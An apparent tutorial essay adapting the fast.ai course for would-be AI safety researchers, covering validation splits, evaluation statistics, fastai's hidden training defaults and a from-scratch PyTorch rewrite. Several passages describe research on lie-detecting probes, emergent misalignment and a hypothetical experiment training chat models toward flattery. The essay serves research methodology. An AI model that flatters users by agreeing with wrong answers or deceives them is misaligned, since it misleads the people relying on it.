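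Next he sorts the photos by loss. A high loss can mean that the model gave a high probability to the wrong answer, or that it predicted the right answer with a low probability. For one photo labelled "black", the model gave "grizzly" a probability of 96 per cent. That leaves at most 4 per cent for "black", so the loss is at least 3.2. A teddy that the model classified correctly with a probability of 72 per cent has a loss of only 0.33. The photo labelled "black" may have the wrong label, although Howard admits he doesn't know enough about bears to say.

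fastai includes a small tool that shows the photos in each category from the highest loss down, with a menu for deleting or relabelling them. Howard looks through the first few teddies, finds one photo that shouldn't be there and deletes it. If the first few look fine, he says, the rest probably are too.

This saves a lot of time, but you won't notice a wrong label if the model makes the same mistake as the person or search engine that supplied it. The list also doesn't show what's missing from the dataset. The researcher Deb Raji gives the example of someone who builds a healthy-skin detector from an image search and gets mostly pictures of young white women touching their faces. As with the birds and forests, testing the model on validation photos from the same search won't reveal the problem.

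Howard cleans the validation photos in the same way and deletes one because he isn't sure it shows a bear. That does little harm in a toy app, but it's risky in research because the tool puts the model's failures at the top of the list. Suppose a model gets 180 of 200 test items right, and the researcher rereads the 20 failures and removes eight as ambiguous. Accuracy rises from 90 to almost 94 per cent, although the model hasn't changed. To avoid this, the researcher can write the exclusion rule in advance and apply it to all 200 items, ideally without seeing the model's answers.

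Reading the worst cases is just as useful with language models. An automatic grader that looks for phrases such as "I can't help with that" will count an answer as a refusal even if the model then gives the instructions. A researcher who reads the answers will find this mistake in a few minutes, but might never notice it from a table of refusal rates. Reading some of the apparent successes is useful too, because graders make mistakes in both directions.

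### Scaling up last

Howard used small experiments to choose a method before moving to longer runs and larger images. Training for twelve passes through larger photos still took under 20 minutes and roughly halved the error rate again. The resulting entry scored 98.27 per cent, well within the top quarter of the competition.

The final entries used much larger networks, which might not fit in the 16 gigabytes of memory on Kaggle's graphics cards. To check quickly, Howard trained each one on only the 337 photos of the rarest disease. Memory use depends on the model and the batch, so training on a tiny dataset uses as much memory as training on the full one.

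When a model didn't fit in memory, Howard used **gradient accumulation**. The program adds up the gradients from a few small batches before updating the parameters, which has nearly the same effect as one large batch but takes less memory. This is also very useful for fine-tuning language models on a single GPU. The buggy loop in lesson 3 accumulated gradients by accident because it never reset the total. Howard finally reached the top of the leaderboard by averaging the predictions of several large networks.

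Larger models don't always help. In the pet-breed example, a 34-layer network got 80 of the 1,478 validation photos wrong, while a 50-layer network with a shorter training schedule got 81 wrong. A learner who started with the larger network would have waited longer for each result without any improvement in accuracy.

### What to hold back for validation

The habits so far all depend on the validation score, which can be misleading if the validation data is too similar to the training data. Thomas (2017), in *How (and why) to create a good validation set*, recommends three sets of data. The model learns from the training set, and the developer uses the validation set to choose between models. The developer then checks the final choice on the **test set**, because trying enough models will turn up one that does well on the validation set by luck.

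In its version of this safeguard, Kaggle shows entrants their scores on only part of the test data during a competition and bases the final ranking on the rest. Anyone who keeps adjusting a model to raise the visible score may overfit to that part of the data and drop in the final ranking. A laboratory that reports its best result on a public benchmark after dozens of attempts runs the same risk of overfitting, but there is usually no hidden test set to reveal it.

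The bird classifier in lesson 1 used a random fifth of the photos for validation. A random split is fine if the new data will look like more of the same, but often it won't, and Thomas gives three examples from Kaggle:

- **Time.** A chain of grocery shops in Ecuador wants to predict its sales for the second half of August 2017. With a random split, the model could fill in a missing Tuesday from the Monday and Wednesday around it, which nobody can do for the future. The last two weeks of the available data make a better validation set.
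- **People.** An insurer wants to detect drivers who are texting or eating. If photos of the same driver appear in both sets, the model can do well by learning the habits of that person. The validation set should contain only drivers who are absent from the training set.
- **Source.** A model has to identify fish from photos taken on fishing boats, and the competition tests it on new boats. The validation set therefore needs boats of its own.

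*Train/validation/test splits & cross-validation*, a university course module by Rudzicz, similarly teaches students to match the split to the decision the model will inform. Thomas goes further and warns against cross-validation, in which each part of the data serves once as the validation set, because it rarely suits real problems. The warning is right when the parts are chosen at random, but it is too strong in general, because a developer can instead leave out one driver or one boat at a time, which often makes good use of a small dataset.

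*Rift* (2026), a paper on deception in language models, shows how hard it can be to choose the right data to hold back from training. It trains a probe on a model's activations to separate lies from honest answers. The training statements cover one subject, such as geography, and the paper then tests the probe on history and science. It measures success by AUC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen lie higher than a randomly chosen honest answer. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. The probe scored 1.000 on every combination of subjects.

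Every lie came from a prompt that invited the model to play a "fiction game", while every honest answer followed a short, direct question. A program that searched the prompt for the game's opening words would also score 1.000 without using any activations, even though no subject appears on both sides of the split. The paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned the format of the prompts, and suggests training on one format of deception and testing on another.

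Such a test would hold back whole templates, as the fisheries competition holds back whole boats. Breaking the link between format and honesty within the data would also help. The researcher could ask the model to play the fiction game but answer truthfully, and find direct questions that it answers falsely even though it can be shown to have the correct information. If the probe fires on truthful answers inside the game, it is detecting the game rather than dishonesty.

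The performance of probes depends heavily on the choice of prompts. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compares 2,000 deception probes and finds that the design of the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation, accounts for 70.6 per cent of the variation in their performance. The layer and the training data matter much less. No single probe was best for every kind of deception. Choosing one probe for all kinds improved AUC by only 0.032, while matching a probe to each kind improved it by 0.108. The larger figure is an upper limit because the probes were chosen after seeing the results. The paper's experiments on synthetic data suggest that people could get close to it if they knew in advance which kind of deception to expect. A researcher who tries hundreds of probes and reports the best one's score on the same test data also gets an inflated score, but can't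 justify it in this way.

### From a better score to a tested claim

Suppose a model answers 180 of 200 test items correctly, and 184 after a change to its training. Someone in a competition would keep the change, but a researcher who wants to claim that it works has to ask how easily the four extra correct answers could have come from luck.

The standard error measures how much a score would typically vary if someone drew a fresh set of items of the same kind. For a proportion p and n items, it is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. With p = 0.9 and n = 200, this gives 0.021, or 2.1 percentage points. If each model had its own 200 items, the difference of two points would have a standard error of about 2.9 points. A 95 per cent confidence interval would run from roughly −3.6 to 7.6 points, so the change might have helped a lot or made the model worse. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting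 a true rise from 90 to 92 per cent, the researcher would need about 3,200 items for each model.

It is better to test both models on the same 200 items, because then only the items on which they differ matter. But a gain of four correct answers could still be due to chance. The new model might have fixed 14 mistakes and made ten new ones, which would be very weak evidence of improvement. Even if it fixed four and made no new ones, all four differences would favor the same model one time in eight by chance alone.

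Miller (2024), who works at Anthropic, argues in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that evaluations of language models are experiments and should use the same statistics as experiments in other sciences. Miller noted that ordinary question-and-answer tests rarely came with error bars. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) show in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the usual formula, based on the central limit theorem (CLT), usually makes error bars too small when a test has fewer than a few hundred items. For example, if a model refuses all of 20 harmful requests, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the true refusal rate were certainly 100 per cent. The Wilson interval, a common alternative, runs from about 84 to 100 per cent. For 180 refusals out of 200, the two methods nearly agree.

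Neither formula accounts for grading errors. Many researchers have a second language model judge the answers. If the true refusal rate is 90 per cent and the judge gets 5 per cent of answers wrong in each direction, the measured rate will average 86 per cent, and adding more prompts will make that figure look more precise without correcting it. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) calls statistical tests on raw judge scores the most dangerous of the common choices. It cites proposed guidelines from the Canadian AI Safety Institute and the US standards agency NIST that call for confidence intervals and steps to reduce judges' errors. A sensible first step is to grade a random sample of the answers by hand and measure how often the judge disagrees.

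Two runs of the same training code can also produce different models, because the order of the data and the starting values of any new parameters depend on a **random seed**, the number that starts the random number generator. Howard fixes the seed in his rice notebooks to make them easier to write, but advises people not to do so in their own analysis. Researchers generally do want to record their seeds so that others can repeat the work, but they should use several.

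Take the experiment on whether training on flattery makes a chat model agree with wrong arithmetic. Imagine that the researcher trains five flattery models and five controls, with different seeds, and measures how often each one agrees with wrong sums:

| | Individual runs | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on flattery | 31%, 24%, 38%, 27%, 35% | 31% |
| Control | 22%, 29%, 19%, 26%, 24% | 24% |

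A researcher with only one model of each kind might have seen a rise of 19 points (38 against 19) or a fall of five (24 against 29). With all ten models, the estimated effect is seven points, and the 95 per cent interval runs from just below zero to about 14. The result is promising but needs more runs. Testing each model on thousands of sums wouldn't settle the question, because most of the uncertainty comes from differences between training runs.

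The controls separate the effect of flattery from that of fine-tuning in general. An **ablation** removes one part of a method at a time to show which parts matter. When Howard enlarged the rice photos, he also trained for more passes, so the halved error rate doesn't show which change was responsible. He also used the same learning rate for different networks, and it may have suited some better than others. Neither problem matters much in a contest, but a paper that claimed one network was better than another would have to address both.

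The quick, informal style of Part 1 still suits early research. People who train newcomers in interpretability often recommend starting in a similar way, with throwaway projects of one to five days, a new chart every few minutes and no fixed plan. They add a second stage, in which the researcher treats a promising pattern as probably false, lists other explanations and designs an experiment to distinguish between them. Part 1 gives learners a lot of practice at the first stage but very little at the second. Learners can combine the two by exploring freely on half of the prompts, writing down their prediction and planned analysis, and then running the other half once.

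## Replacing the fastai library with plain PyTorch

To compare two training runs fairly, a researcher has to know everything that differed between them. Much of this is hidden in Part 1 because fastai sets the optimiser, the learning-rate schedule and many other settings by default. Most of these defaults are sensible, but someone running a safety experiment has to be able to see and change them. Rebuilding one of the course's models in plain PyTorch is a good way to learn how.

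### The layers of the library

Howard and Gugger (2020) wanted fastai to combine the brevity of Keras, the library used in the first version of the course, with the flexibility of PyTorch. They built it in layers. The top layer has ready-made functions for images, text, tables and recommendations, which train a model in about five lines of code. The lower layers let people change one part of the process without rewriting the rest.

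The five settings that described the bird photos in lesson 1 make up a **data block**. Preparing data takes several steps, and it is easy to leave one out or do them in the wrong order. Version 1 of the library let users chain the steps in any order, which Howard and Gugger came to see as a mistake because the order matters. A data block has a fixed slot for each step. It produces the `dls` object, which holds both the training and validation data and shuffles only the training data, so a beginner is unlikely to forget to set aside validation data.

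The **Learner** object combines the data with a model, a loss and an optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into updates). Because these are all in one place, fastai can fill in what the user leaves out. For example, if the data block defines the outputs as categories, fastai picks a suitable loss. It also puts the model and the data on the same device and prints the validation results after each pass through the training data.

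Earlier versions of fastai had a simple top layer over complicated code, and anyone with an unusual idea had to rewrite large parts of that code. The 2020 version added a middle layer of smaller pieces, including callbacks, which run extra code at fixed points in the training loop. Learners rebuild these callbacks in Part 2. Another piece separates an optimiser's record of past gradients from the update itself. This let Howard and Gugger add a newer form of weight decay by changing one line, whereas PyTorch had needed a new class of more than 50 lines.

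Underneath fastai, PyTorch does the arithmetic and computes the gradients. The model inside a fastai Learner is an ordinary PyTorch model, so a researcher can take it out and train it with other code, or put an existing PyTorch model in. Howard and Gugger show how to put one in, using PyTorch's official example for handwritten digits. They delete the 30 lines that train and test the model and replace the four-line loop with three lines of fastai. A future safety researcher should learn to write those 30 lines.

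### What `fine_tune` does

Typing two question marks before a function's name in a notebook prints its source code. The source of `fine_tune` is short, and a learner posted it in the forum thread *"fine_tune" vs. "fit_one_cycle"* to explain how the two commands differ. With the default values filled in, the bird classifier's `learn.fine_tune(3)` is equivalent to:

```
learn.freeze()
learn.fit_one_cycle(1, slice(0.002), pct_start=0.99)
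learn.unfreeze()
learn.fit_one_cycle(3, slice(0.00001, 0.001), pct_start=0.3, div=5)
```

Before any of this runs, `vision_learner` cuts off the last part of the pretrained network, which sorted photos into ImageNet's 1,000 categories. It keeps the rest, called the **body**, and attaches a new **head** to classify birds and forests. The head starts with random parameters. If the whole network trained at once, the first updates to the body would depend on this untrained head and could damage features that took a long time to learn. The first line therefore **freezes** the body, so that training doesn't change its parameters.

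The second line trains the head for one **epoch**, a full pass through the training data. The learning rate climbs from 0.00008 to 0.002 over nearly the whole epoch. In the forum thread *Two epochs being trained when one specified*, a learner was puzzled that `fine_tune(1)` ran two epochs. The first was this epoch of head training, which `fine_tune` adds to the number requested, so `fine_tune(3)` runs four.

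fastai then halves the base rate to 0.001, unfreezes the body and trains everything for three epochs. The early layers of an image network detect edges and patches of colour, which are useful for almost any photo, so they need smaller changes than later layers. fastai divides a ResNet into three groups of layers and spreads the learning rates evenly on a logarithmic scale. The first group gets 0.00001, the second 0.0001 and the head 0.001. These are only the peaks. Each rate starts at a fifth of its peak, rises for the first 30 per cent of the steps and then falls almost to zero.

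The grouping depends on the network. By default, the library's source code in *21 vision.learner.ipynb* splits a model into only two groups, body and head. A ConvNeXt uses this default, so its entire body trains at 0.00001. With the default rates, Howard's one-word change from a ResNet to a ConvNeXt in lesson 3 therefore also cut the learning rate for the later part of the body by a factor of ten, though the ConvNeXt still did better than the ResNet.

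fastai also keeps training a ResNet's **batch normalisation** layers while the rest of the body is frozen. These layers rescale activations using the mean and spread of the current batch, and keep running averages for use after training. Howard and Gugger tried many ways of handling them and found that the choice could change the error rate by as much as 300 per cent. Never freezing them was the only approach that worked well on every dataset they tried, and the documentation page *Learner, Metrics, Callbacks* lists it as the default. While the rest of the body is frozen, these layers train at a learning rate of up to 0.0002, a tenth of the head's.

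A report that only the head had changed would be wrong. Current language models mostly normalise each token separately and keep no running averages, so this exact problem rarely arises with them. It is still worth saving the parameters before a run and checking afterwards that the frozen ones haven't changed.

### Other choices the learner doesn't see

`fine_tune` is only one of several places where fastai makes decisions. The others that matter most for the course's image models are these:

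- **The starting parameters.** TorchVision, PyTorch's image library, offers two sets of pretrained parameters for ResNet-50, with accuracies of 76.1 and 80.9 per cent on ImageNet. *Vision learner*, another documentation page, explains that fastai uses TorchVision's default, so the same line of code can start from a different model after an upgrade.
- **Normalisation of the photos.** `vision_learner` rescales pixel values to match the data the pretrained network learned from. It adds this step to `dls` itself, and a hand-written loop that borrows `dls` gets rescaled photos only if `vision_learner` has already run or the user has added the step.
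- **Cropping.** fastai resizes photos by cropping unless the user chooses another method. *Vision augmentation* specifies a random crop in training and a central one in validation. The bird notebook avoids this by squashing the photos.
- **Augmentation**, which means altering the training photos at random to get more variety. The user has to ask for it, but the single call `aug_transforms()` then adds flips, rotations of up to ten degrees, zooming, warping and changes of lighting. Flipping is harmless for birds but would ruin a model meant to tell left-pointing arrows from right-pointing ones.
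- **Weight decay**, which shrinks parameters slightly at every step to discourage memorisation. fastai applies it at a strength of 0.01 but exempts normalisation layers and biases, the constants that a layer adds to its sums.

fastai's version of the optimiser Adam also has unusual settings. Adam divides each parameter's update by the recent typical size of its gradient, so that parameters with small gradients still move. It adds a small constant, epsilon, to avoid dividing by zero. PyTorch sets epsilon to 0.00000001, while fastai's *Optimizers* page gives 0.00001 and says that this works better in a wide range of situations. For a parameter whose gradient is steady at 0.000001, PyTorch's setting gives a step of 99 per cent of the learning rate, and fastai's gives 9 per cent. Nobody would guess this from reading a notebook.

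The learning-rate schedule could easily mislead a safety researcher. The notebook *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Networks for Image Classification* trains a ResNet-34 on the 37 pet breeds from lesson 3. With the body frozen, the model got 167 of the 1,478 validation photos wrong. It got 212 wrong after the first epoch with the body unfrozen, and 118 after the second, as the learning rate fell towards zero. The 212 errors reflect the learning rate at that point as much as how much the model had learned.

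Suppose a researcher uses the same schedule to fine-tune a chat model on flattery for five epochs, and tests it after each one. Flattery rises sharply in the second epoch and has levelled off by the fifth. The learning rate peaks halfway through the second epoch, which accounts for 36 per cent of the sum of the learning rates over all steps. The fifth accounts for about 2 per cent. Flattery may have stopped rising because training had almost stopped, so these results alone don't show that the model picks up the habit quickly and then reaches a ceiling.

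A control model with the same schedule wouldn't settle the question, because its training slows down too. A researcher who knows the schedule exists could easily hold the learning rate constant after a short warm-up, or train five separate models for one to five epochs, each with its own complete schedule.

### The exercise: rebuild the pet classifier

The pet classifier from lesson 3 is a good model to rebuild, because it is large enough for fastai's choices to matter and small enough to train many times. The notebook's fastai run took about three and a half minutes. The notebook then replicates part of it in PyTorch, with the comment that fastai's conveniences "aren't magic". The PyTorch version leaves out the learning-rate schedule and still uses fastai to load the photos, so a learner can treat it as a partial solution.

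The core of the rewrite is a loop like this, for the epochs after unfreezing:

```
for epoch in range(3):
    model.train()
    for xb, yb in train_loader:
        loss = loss_fn(model(xb), yb)
        loss.backward()
        opt.step()
        schedule.step()
        opt.zero_grad()

    model.eval()
    wrong = 0
    with torch.no_grad():
        for xb, yb in valid_loader:
            wrong += (model(xb).argmax(dim=1) != yb).sum().item()
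    print(epoch, wrong)
```

`xb` holds a batch of photos and `yb` their breeds. `loss.backward()` computes the gradients, `opt.step()` updates the parameters, and `opt.zero_grad()` resets the gradients, a step missing from Howard's loop in lesson 3. `model.eval()` turns off dropout and switches batch normalisation to its running averages. Without that line the code would still run, but the prediction for one photo would depend on the other photos in its batch. The validation photos would also change the running averages, even though the model isn't training on them.

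A learner can start by saving the list of validation photos, so that both versions use the same split, and then train the fastai version with five different random seeds and note the error rates. The first rewrite keeps fastai's data loaders and replaces only the model and the training loop, so any gap in error rates must come from those. The learner writes their own data loading last.

Before any training, the loss should be close to ln 37, or about 3.61, which is the loss of a model that gives all 37 breeds the same probability. The notebook's model had a loss of 3.88 on its first batch, which is reasonable for a random head. A loss of 15 would mean that something was wrong, perhaps the scale of the outputs.

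A simple first version will differ from fastai in most of these ways:

| | fastai's default | Simple PyTorch version |
|---|---|---|
| New head | two linear layers with dropout, about 546,000 parameters | one linear layer, about 19,000 parameters |
| Learning rate | rises, then falls; lower for earlier layers | constant and the same everywhere |
| Adam's memory for squared gradients | 0.99 | 0.999 |
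| Adam's epsilon | 0.00001 | 0.00000001 |
| Weight decay | 0.01, with exemptions | none |
| Normalisation layers in the frozen body | parameters keep training | parameters stay fixed, running averages still change |

Adding fastai's choices to the rewrite one at a time makes it possible to record what each does to the error rate. PyTorch's `OneCycleLR` produces the same kind of schedule as fastai, but it defines the final rate relative to the starting rate rather than the peak, so matching fastai's last phase takes `div_factor=5` and `final_div_factor=20000`. Weight decay also needs care. Passing `weight_decay=0.01` to PyTorch's plain Adam adds the decay to the gradient, so Adam rescales the decay too. Gugger and Howard (2018), in *AdamW and Super-convergence is now the fastest way to train neural nets*, announced that fastai and the course would adopt their results with AdamW, a variant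 that shrinks the parameters directly, so the rewrite should use AdamW too.

The goal is to reproduce fastai's result within the variation between runs. Suppose each version's error rate has a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points across seeds. The difference between the two versions' five-run averages then has a standard error of about 0.25 points. A gap of 0.3 points could easily be chance, but a gap of a full point means some difference between the versions is still unexplained.

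A small bug can change the error rate by less than the normal variation between runs, so similar error rates don't prove that the two versions do the same thing. A stricter test is to give both versions the same head, starting parameters and batch, turn dropout off and compare the losses, which should agree to several decimal places. The test then runs one update in each version and compares the parameters. If the losses or parameters disagree, the learner has only one training step to check, which is far easier than explaining a slightly worse result after three epochs.

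By running ablations, the learner will probably find that many of the differences in the table don't matter for pets, which is useful to know.

### What safety researchers use instead

Published safety experiments on language models rarely use fastai. Howard and Gugger describe the library's own text models as based on AWD-LSTM, a design older than today's transformers. fastai also converts text to lower case and inserts special tokens to mark capitals, but a pretrained GPT-style model needs exactly the tokens it was trained with. Outside developers have written connectors to Hugging Face Transformers, but these give the researcher another layer of code to understand.

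Most researchers who train open-weight models use PyTorch with Transformers, often with two other Hugging Face libraries, PEFT and TRL. PEFT trains a small number of added parameters while the original model stays frozen, and TRL provides training loops for fine-tuning on conversations and for reinforcement learning. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code and found that they then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. The published code for the open-weight models uses TRL with Unsloth, which makes fine-tuning faster and reduces memory use. It generates the answers with vLLM, a library for running models quickly.

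Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK's AI Security Institute, is a common choice for evaluations. The researcher supplies the prompts, a procedure for getting answers and a method of scoring them, and Inspect runs the test and logs every conversation. Anthropic built Petri on top of Inspect and released it in October 2025. It uses one model to test another over long conversations. EleutherAI's Language Model Evaluation Harness does a similar job to Inspect for standard benchmarks. Researchers who study a model's activations also need interpretability libraries.

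Transformers and TRL, like fastai, have hidden defaults. The Trainer in Transformers lowers the learning rate linearly to zero unless the user picks another schedule. Over five epochs, the first epoch accounts for 36 per cent of the summed learning rate and the last for 4 per cent, so the flattery experiment would have much the same problem. In 2025, TRL's fine-tuning trainer also truncated each conversation to 1,024 tokens by default. If the flattering replies come at the end of long conversations, the model might never train on them, and the researcher could conclude that flattery has no effect. Anyone who has traced such differences in fastai will know to print the full configuration and look at a few processed examples before training.

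It also helps to record the version of every library and the exact revision of the model, because an update can change the model, as a TorchVision upgrade can change a ResNet.

### When to stop using fastai

fastai is still a maintained library. Version 2.8.7 came out in February 2026, according to the package listing *fastai 2.8.7*, and 2.8.12 followed on 9 September. Some of the work is upkeep. NewReleases, a site that tracks software updates, lists support for PyTorch 2.9 and two small fixes for version 2.8.5. That is good news for learners, because code from 2022 would otherwise soon stop working with current versions of PyTorch.

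pepy.tech's *fastai* page, which tracks downloads, counted about 283,000 in 30 days. That isn't the number of users, since the figure includes automated installations. Nearly 18 per cent of the past quarter's downloads were of version 1.0.61, which predates the 2020 rewrite, so part of the traffic probably comes from old projects that nobody has updated. The numbers show that fastai is still in use, but they aren't a reason for a safety researcher to specialise in it.

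There is still a good case for starting with fastai, because it lets a beginner finish a real project in an evening, with a validation set and decent settings, before writing any of the underlying code. Howard and Gugger also point out that research code is often hard to reuse. The original code for mixup, a technique that blends pairs of training examples, worked with only one dataset and one optimiser, so combining it with other methods meant rewriting most of it. A library of interchangeable parts makes such combinations easier to test.

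Part 2 also answers part of the objection, because learners rebuild a training framework themselves and can see why fastai is designed the way it is. But many people who want to do safety research won't get that far before their first experiment. *Welcome to fastai*, the package page, offers guides for moving from plain PyTorch to fastai, but these learners need the reverse.

The best time for the rewrite is right after lesson 5, when the learner has just written a small network by hand and still remembers what each part of the loop does. It could take a weekend, mostly to find out why its results differ from fastai's. Once the rewrite works, there is little reason to go back to fastai for experiments on language models. A learner can still use fastai for the remaining lessons, where it saves time and the exact settings don't matter.

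## Building a training framework from scratch in Part 2

After rewriting the pet classifier, a learner knows what fastai was doing but still relies on PyTorch to compute the gradients, batch the photos and update the parameters. In Part 2, learners write simple versions of the code for these steps too. *Part 2 overview* defines "from scratch" as using only Python and its standard library. Howard promises to use PyTorch only after the class has built everything it needs in pure Python.

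The course lets learners use a professional tool once they have built their own version. In *Lesson 16*, Howard writes a small class that tracks accuracy over many batches, then replaces it with torcheval, an official PyTorch library for the same job. He tells students that they have built their own, so "that means we're allowed to use theirs". He also warns that many of torcheval's metrics seemed to go wrong on data held on a graphics card (GPU). Learners can quickly check torcheval's results against their own version.

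Howard applies the rule loosely. PyTorch stores numbers in **tensors**, which are grids with any number of dimensions. The course's pure-Python equivalent is a three-line class that can look up one pixel of an image. After writing it, learners may use PyTorch tensors for everything. The ban on fastai is stricter. In the forum thread *Lesson 16 official topic*, a learner got a confusing error after importing fastai's Learner instead of the one from **miniai**, the framework that the class builds. The person who replied advised against importing anything from fastai.

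A random number generator is one of the first things learners build, in lesson 10. It keeps three whole numbers as its state and updates them at every call. Howard then splits the running program into two copies and generates a random number in each. Both print 0.956 because they inherited the same state, and PyTorch's generator also repeats numbers across copies. Suppose a researcher collects 500 answers from a chatbot by running five copies of a program that produces 100 each. If the copies start with the same random state, there may be only 100 different answers, and error bars calculated for 500 would be less than half as wide as they should be.

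### Matrix multiplication

Most of the arithmetic in a neural network is matrix multiplication. The course's example uses five images of handwritten digits, each with 784 pixels, and a table of parameters with 784 rows and ten columns. For each image and each column, the program multiplies each pixel by the corresponding parameter and adds up the results. Learners first write this as three nested loops, which perform 5 × 10 × 784 = 39,200 multiplications.

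The rest of lesson 11 and part of lesson 12 make this faster. Kemer (2023), in *Matrix multiplication from foundations*, republished the course notebook with these timings:

| Method | 5 images | 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| Three Python loops | 227 ms | |
| Inner loop compiled with Numba | 0.15 ms | |
| Broadcasting | 0.07 ms | 663 ms |
| Einsum | | 15.1 ms |
| PyTorch's own multiplication | | 15.2 ms |
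| Hand-written GPU function | | 3.6 ms |
| PyTorch on the GPU | | 0.46 ms |

The loops are slow because Python handles each multiplication separately, taking about six microseconds for each. Numba, a compiler for numerical Python, turns the inner loop into machine code.

**Broadcasting** lets PyTorch combine tensors of different shapes as if it had copied the smaller one to fit. PyTorch compares the shapes from the last dimension backwards, and two dimensions are compatible if they are equal or one of them is 1. PyTorch can therefore multiply an image stored as a 784 × 1 column by all ten columns of the 784 × 10 table at once, leaving only the loop over images.

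**Einsum** describes a matrix product in a short code, `ik,kj->ij`. A letter that appears in both inputs marks numbers to multiply, and a letter missing from the output marks a dimension to sum over. Published interpretability code uses einsum a lot, so it's worth learning to read.

To use the GPU, learners write a function that calculates one cell of the answer. The GPU runs it for all 500,000 cells, many at a time.

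The notebook gives a total speed-up of around five million, calculated by multiplying a gain measured on five images by another measured on 50,000. This figure is about right if the loops' time grows in proportion to the number of images. They would then take about 38 minutes on the full dataset, which is about five million times as long as the GPU's 0.46 milliseconds. However, the GPU timing leaves out copying the 157 megabytes of images to the card, which takes several times longer than multiplying them.

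A GPU can be slower than an ordinary processor. Bakshi (2025), in *The Evolution of Matrix Multiplication*, repeated the exercise on an RTX 3090 card. With 50,000 images, the GPU took 0.54 milliseconds and the processor 5.8, but with five images the GPU was six times slower. The broadcasting version, which still loops over the images, took 2.9 seconds on the GPU and 1.3 on the processor. Bakshi didn't know why, but the likely reason is that every GPU operation takes a fixed amount of time to start, and the loop repeats that delay for each image. Sending prompts to a language model one at a time wastes most of the GPU's capacity in much the same way, and grouping them into batches can save hours.

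Broadcasting can also hide mistakes. Suppose a network's predictions for 10,000 images have shape 10,000 × 1, and the correct answers are a plain list of 10,000 numbers. Subtracting one from the other should give 10,000 errors, but it gives 100 million, because PyTorch subtracts every answer from every prediction. The average of their squares looks like a normal loss, and training reduces it by making the model predict the average answer for every image. A researcher who wrote a probe with this bug might conclude that the activations contain no information.

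### Backpropagation by hand

Lesson 13 explains how to calculate gradients. It requires more mathematics than anything in Part 1, and a post in *Lesson 13 official topic* tells learners to make sure they know derivatives and the chain rule before they start. When one quantity depends on a second, and the second on a third, the chain rule multiplies the two rates of change to give the first quantity's rate of change with respect to the third. **Backpropagation** calculates gradients by applying this rule backward through the network, starting from the loss.

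Take a network with one input x = 2, one weight w = 3, a constant b = −1 and a ReLU, and suppose the correct answer is 4. The forward pass is:

- z = wx + b = 3 × 2 − 1 = 5
- output = max(0, z) = 5
- loss = (output − 4)² = 1

The backward pass starts from the loss:

- If the output rises slightly, the loss rises 2 × (5 − 4) = 2 times as much.
- The ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged, so the rate for z is also 2.
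- Raising w by a small amount raises z by x = 2 times that amount, so the gradient for w is 2 × 2 = 4.
- Raising b raises z by the same amount, so the gradient for b is 2.

With a learning rate of 0.1, w becomes 3 − 0.4 = 2.6 and b becomes −1 − 0.2 = −1.2. The output is now 2.6 × 2 − 1.2 = 4, and the loss is 0.

I chose these numbers so that one step removes the whole error. Each step removes a share of the error equal to 2 × learning rate × (x² + 1), which here is exactly 1. If x were 3 and the correct answer 7, the error would again start at 1, but the share would be 2. The output would go from 8 to 6, leaving the loss at 1, and the next step would return the output to 8.

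A real network also has to fit many examples with the same parameters. Suppose a second example has x = 1 and a correct answer of 2. The original parameters got it right, since 3 × 1 − 1 = 2. After the update, the output is 1.4 and the loss is 0.36, so the step that fixed the first example made the second one wrong. Fine-tuning can damage a language model's unrelated skills for the same reason. In a deep network, each gradient also gives the effect of changing one parameter alone, but the update changes all of them at once. That estimate is accurate only for small steps, so training takes thousands of them.

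It's easy to check a gradient by experiment. Raising w from 3 to 3.001 raises the loss from 1 to 1.004004, which gives a rate of 4.004, close to the 4 from the chain rule. But this method needs another run of the network for every parameter, or 7,840 runs for the digit table alone, while backpropagation gets every gradient in one backward pass.

For a batch of examples, the same rules become matrix multiplications. If X holds the inputs to a layer, W its weights and G the gradients for its outputs, then the gradient for the weights is XᵀG and the gradient passed to the previous layer is GWᵀ (the T means swapping rows and columns). The first formula uses X, so the program has to keep X in memory after the forward pass. This is one reason training a language model takes much more memory than running it.

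Learners also meet a problem with the numbers themselves. To turn a model's scores into probabilities, a program raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. In the 32-bit format that PyTorch uses by default, e⁸⁹ is already too large to store. The solution in lesson 13 is to subtract the largest score m first:

log(e^a + e^b) = m + log(e^(a−m) + e^(b−m))

With scores of 100 and 98, the right-hand side is 100 + log(1 + e⁻²), or about 100.13, so the loss is about 0.13 if the first answer is correct. Anyone who calculates token probabilities from a language model's raw scores needs the same trick, or a PyTorch function that includes it.

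### Layers, data and optimisers

By lesson 14, the training code works but is long and repetitive. According to the lesson's course page, learners tidy it up by building their own versions of PyTorch's main components.

A **module** is a layer or a whole network that keeps track of its own parameters. Learners write a class that records every layer assigned to it, so that one command can list all the parameters for the optimiser. PyTorch's version does this too, but it doesn't register layers stored in an ordinary Python list. The optimiser never receives those layers' parameters, so it trains only the rest of the model, and PyTorch gives no error.

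A **dataset** returns the example at a given position, and a **data loader** chooses the positions, collects the examples and joins them into a batch. The training loader shuffles the positions. In *minai*, Howard and Whitaker's packaged version of miniai, validation batches are twice as large as training batches. They can be larger because validation needs no gradients and so uses less memory.

The first optimiser learners build does plain gradient descent. In lesson 18 they build more elaborate ones, including Adam. After writing Adam, they can see where its constant epsilon goes and why fastai's larger value matters.

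### miniai and its callbacks

The first version of miniai's Learner runs the training loop with a fixed learning rate, a fixed device and accuracy as the only metric. Trying anything else means editing the loop. *Learner Pt.1* (2023), a student's notes on lesson 16, points out that a training function soon gets very complicated if every experiment adds to it. Copying the function for each experiment isn't much better, because people fix a bug in one copy and forget the others.

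The solution in miniai is **callbacks**. Before and after each training run, epoch and batch, the Learner goes through its callbacks and runs any method with the matching name, such as `before_fit` or `after_batch`. A callback can read or change anything that belongs to the Learner, including the current batch and the model. One callback moves the data to the GPU, another records the metrics, and a third draws a progress bar.

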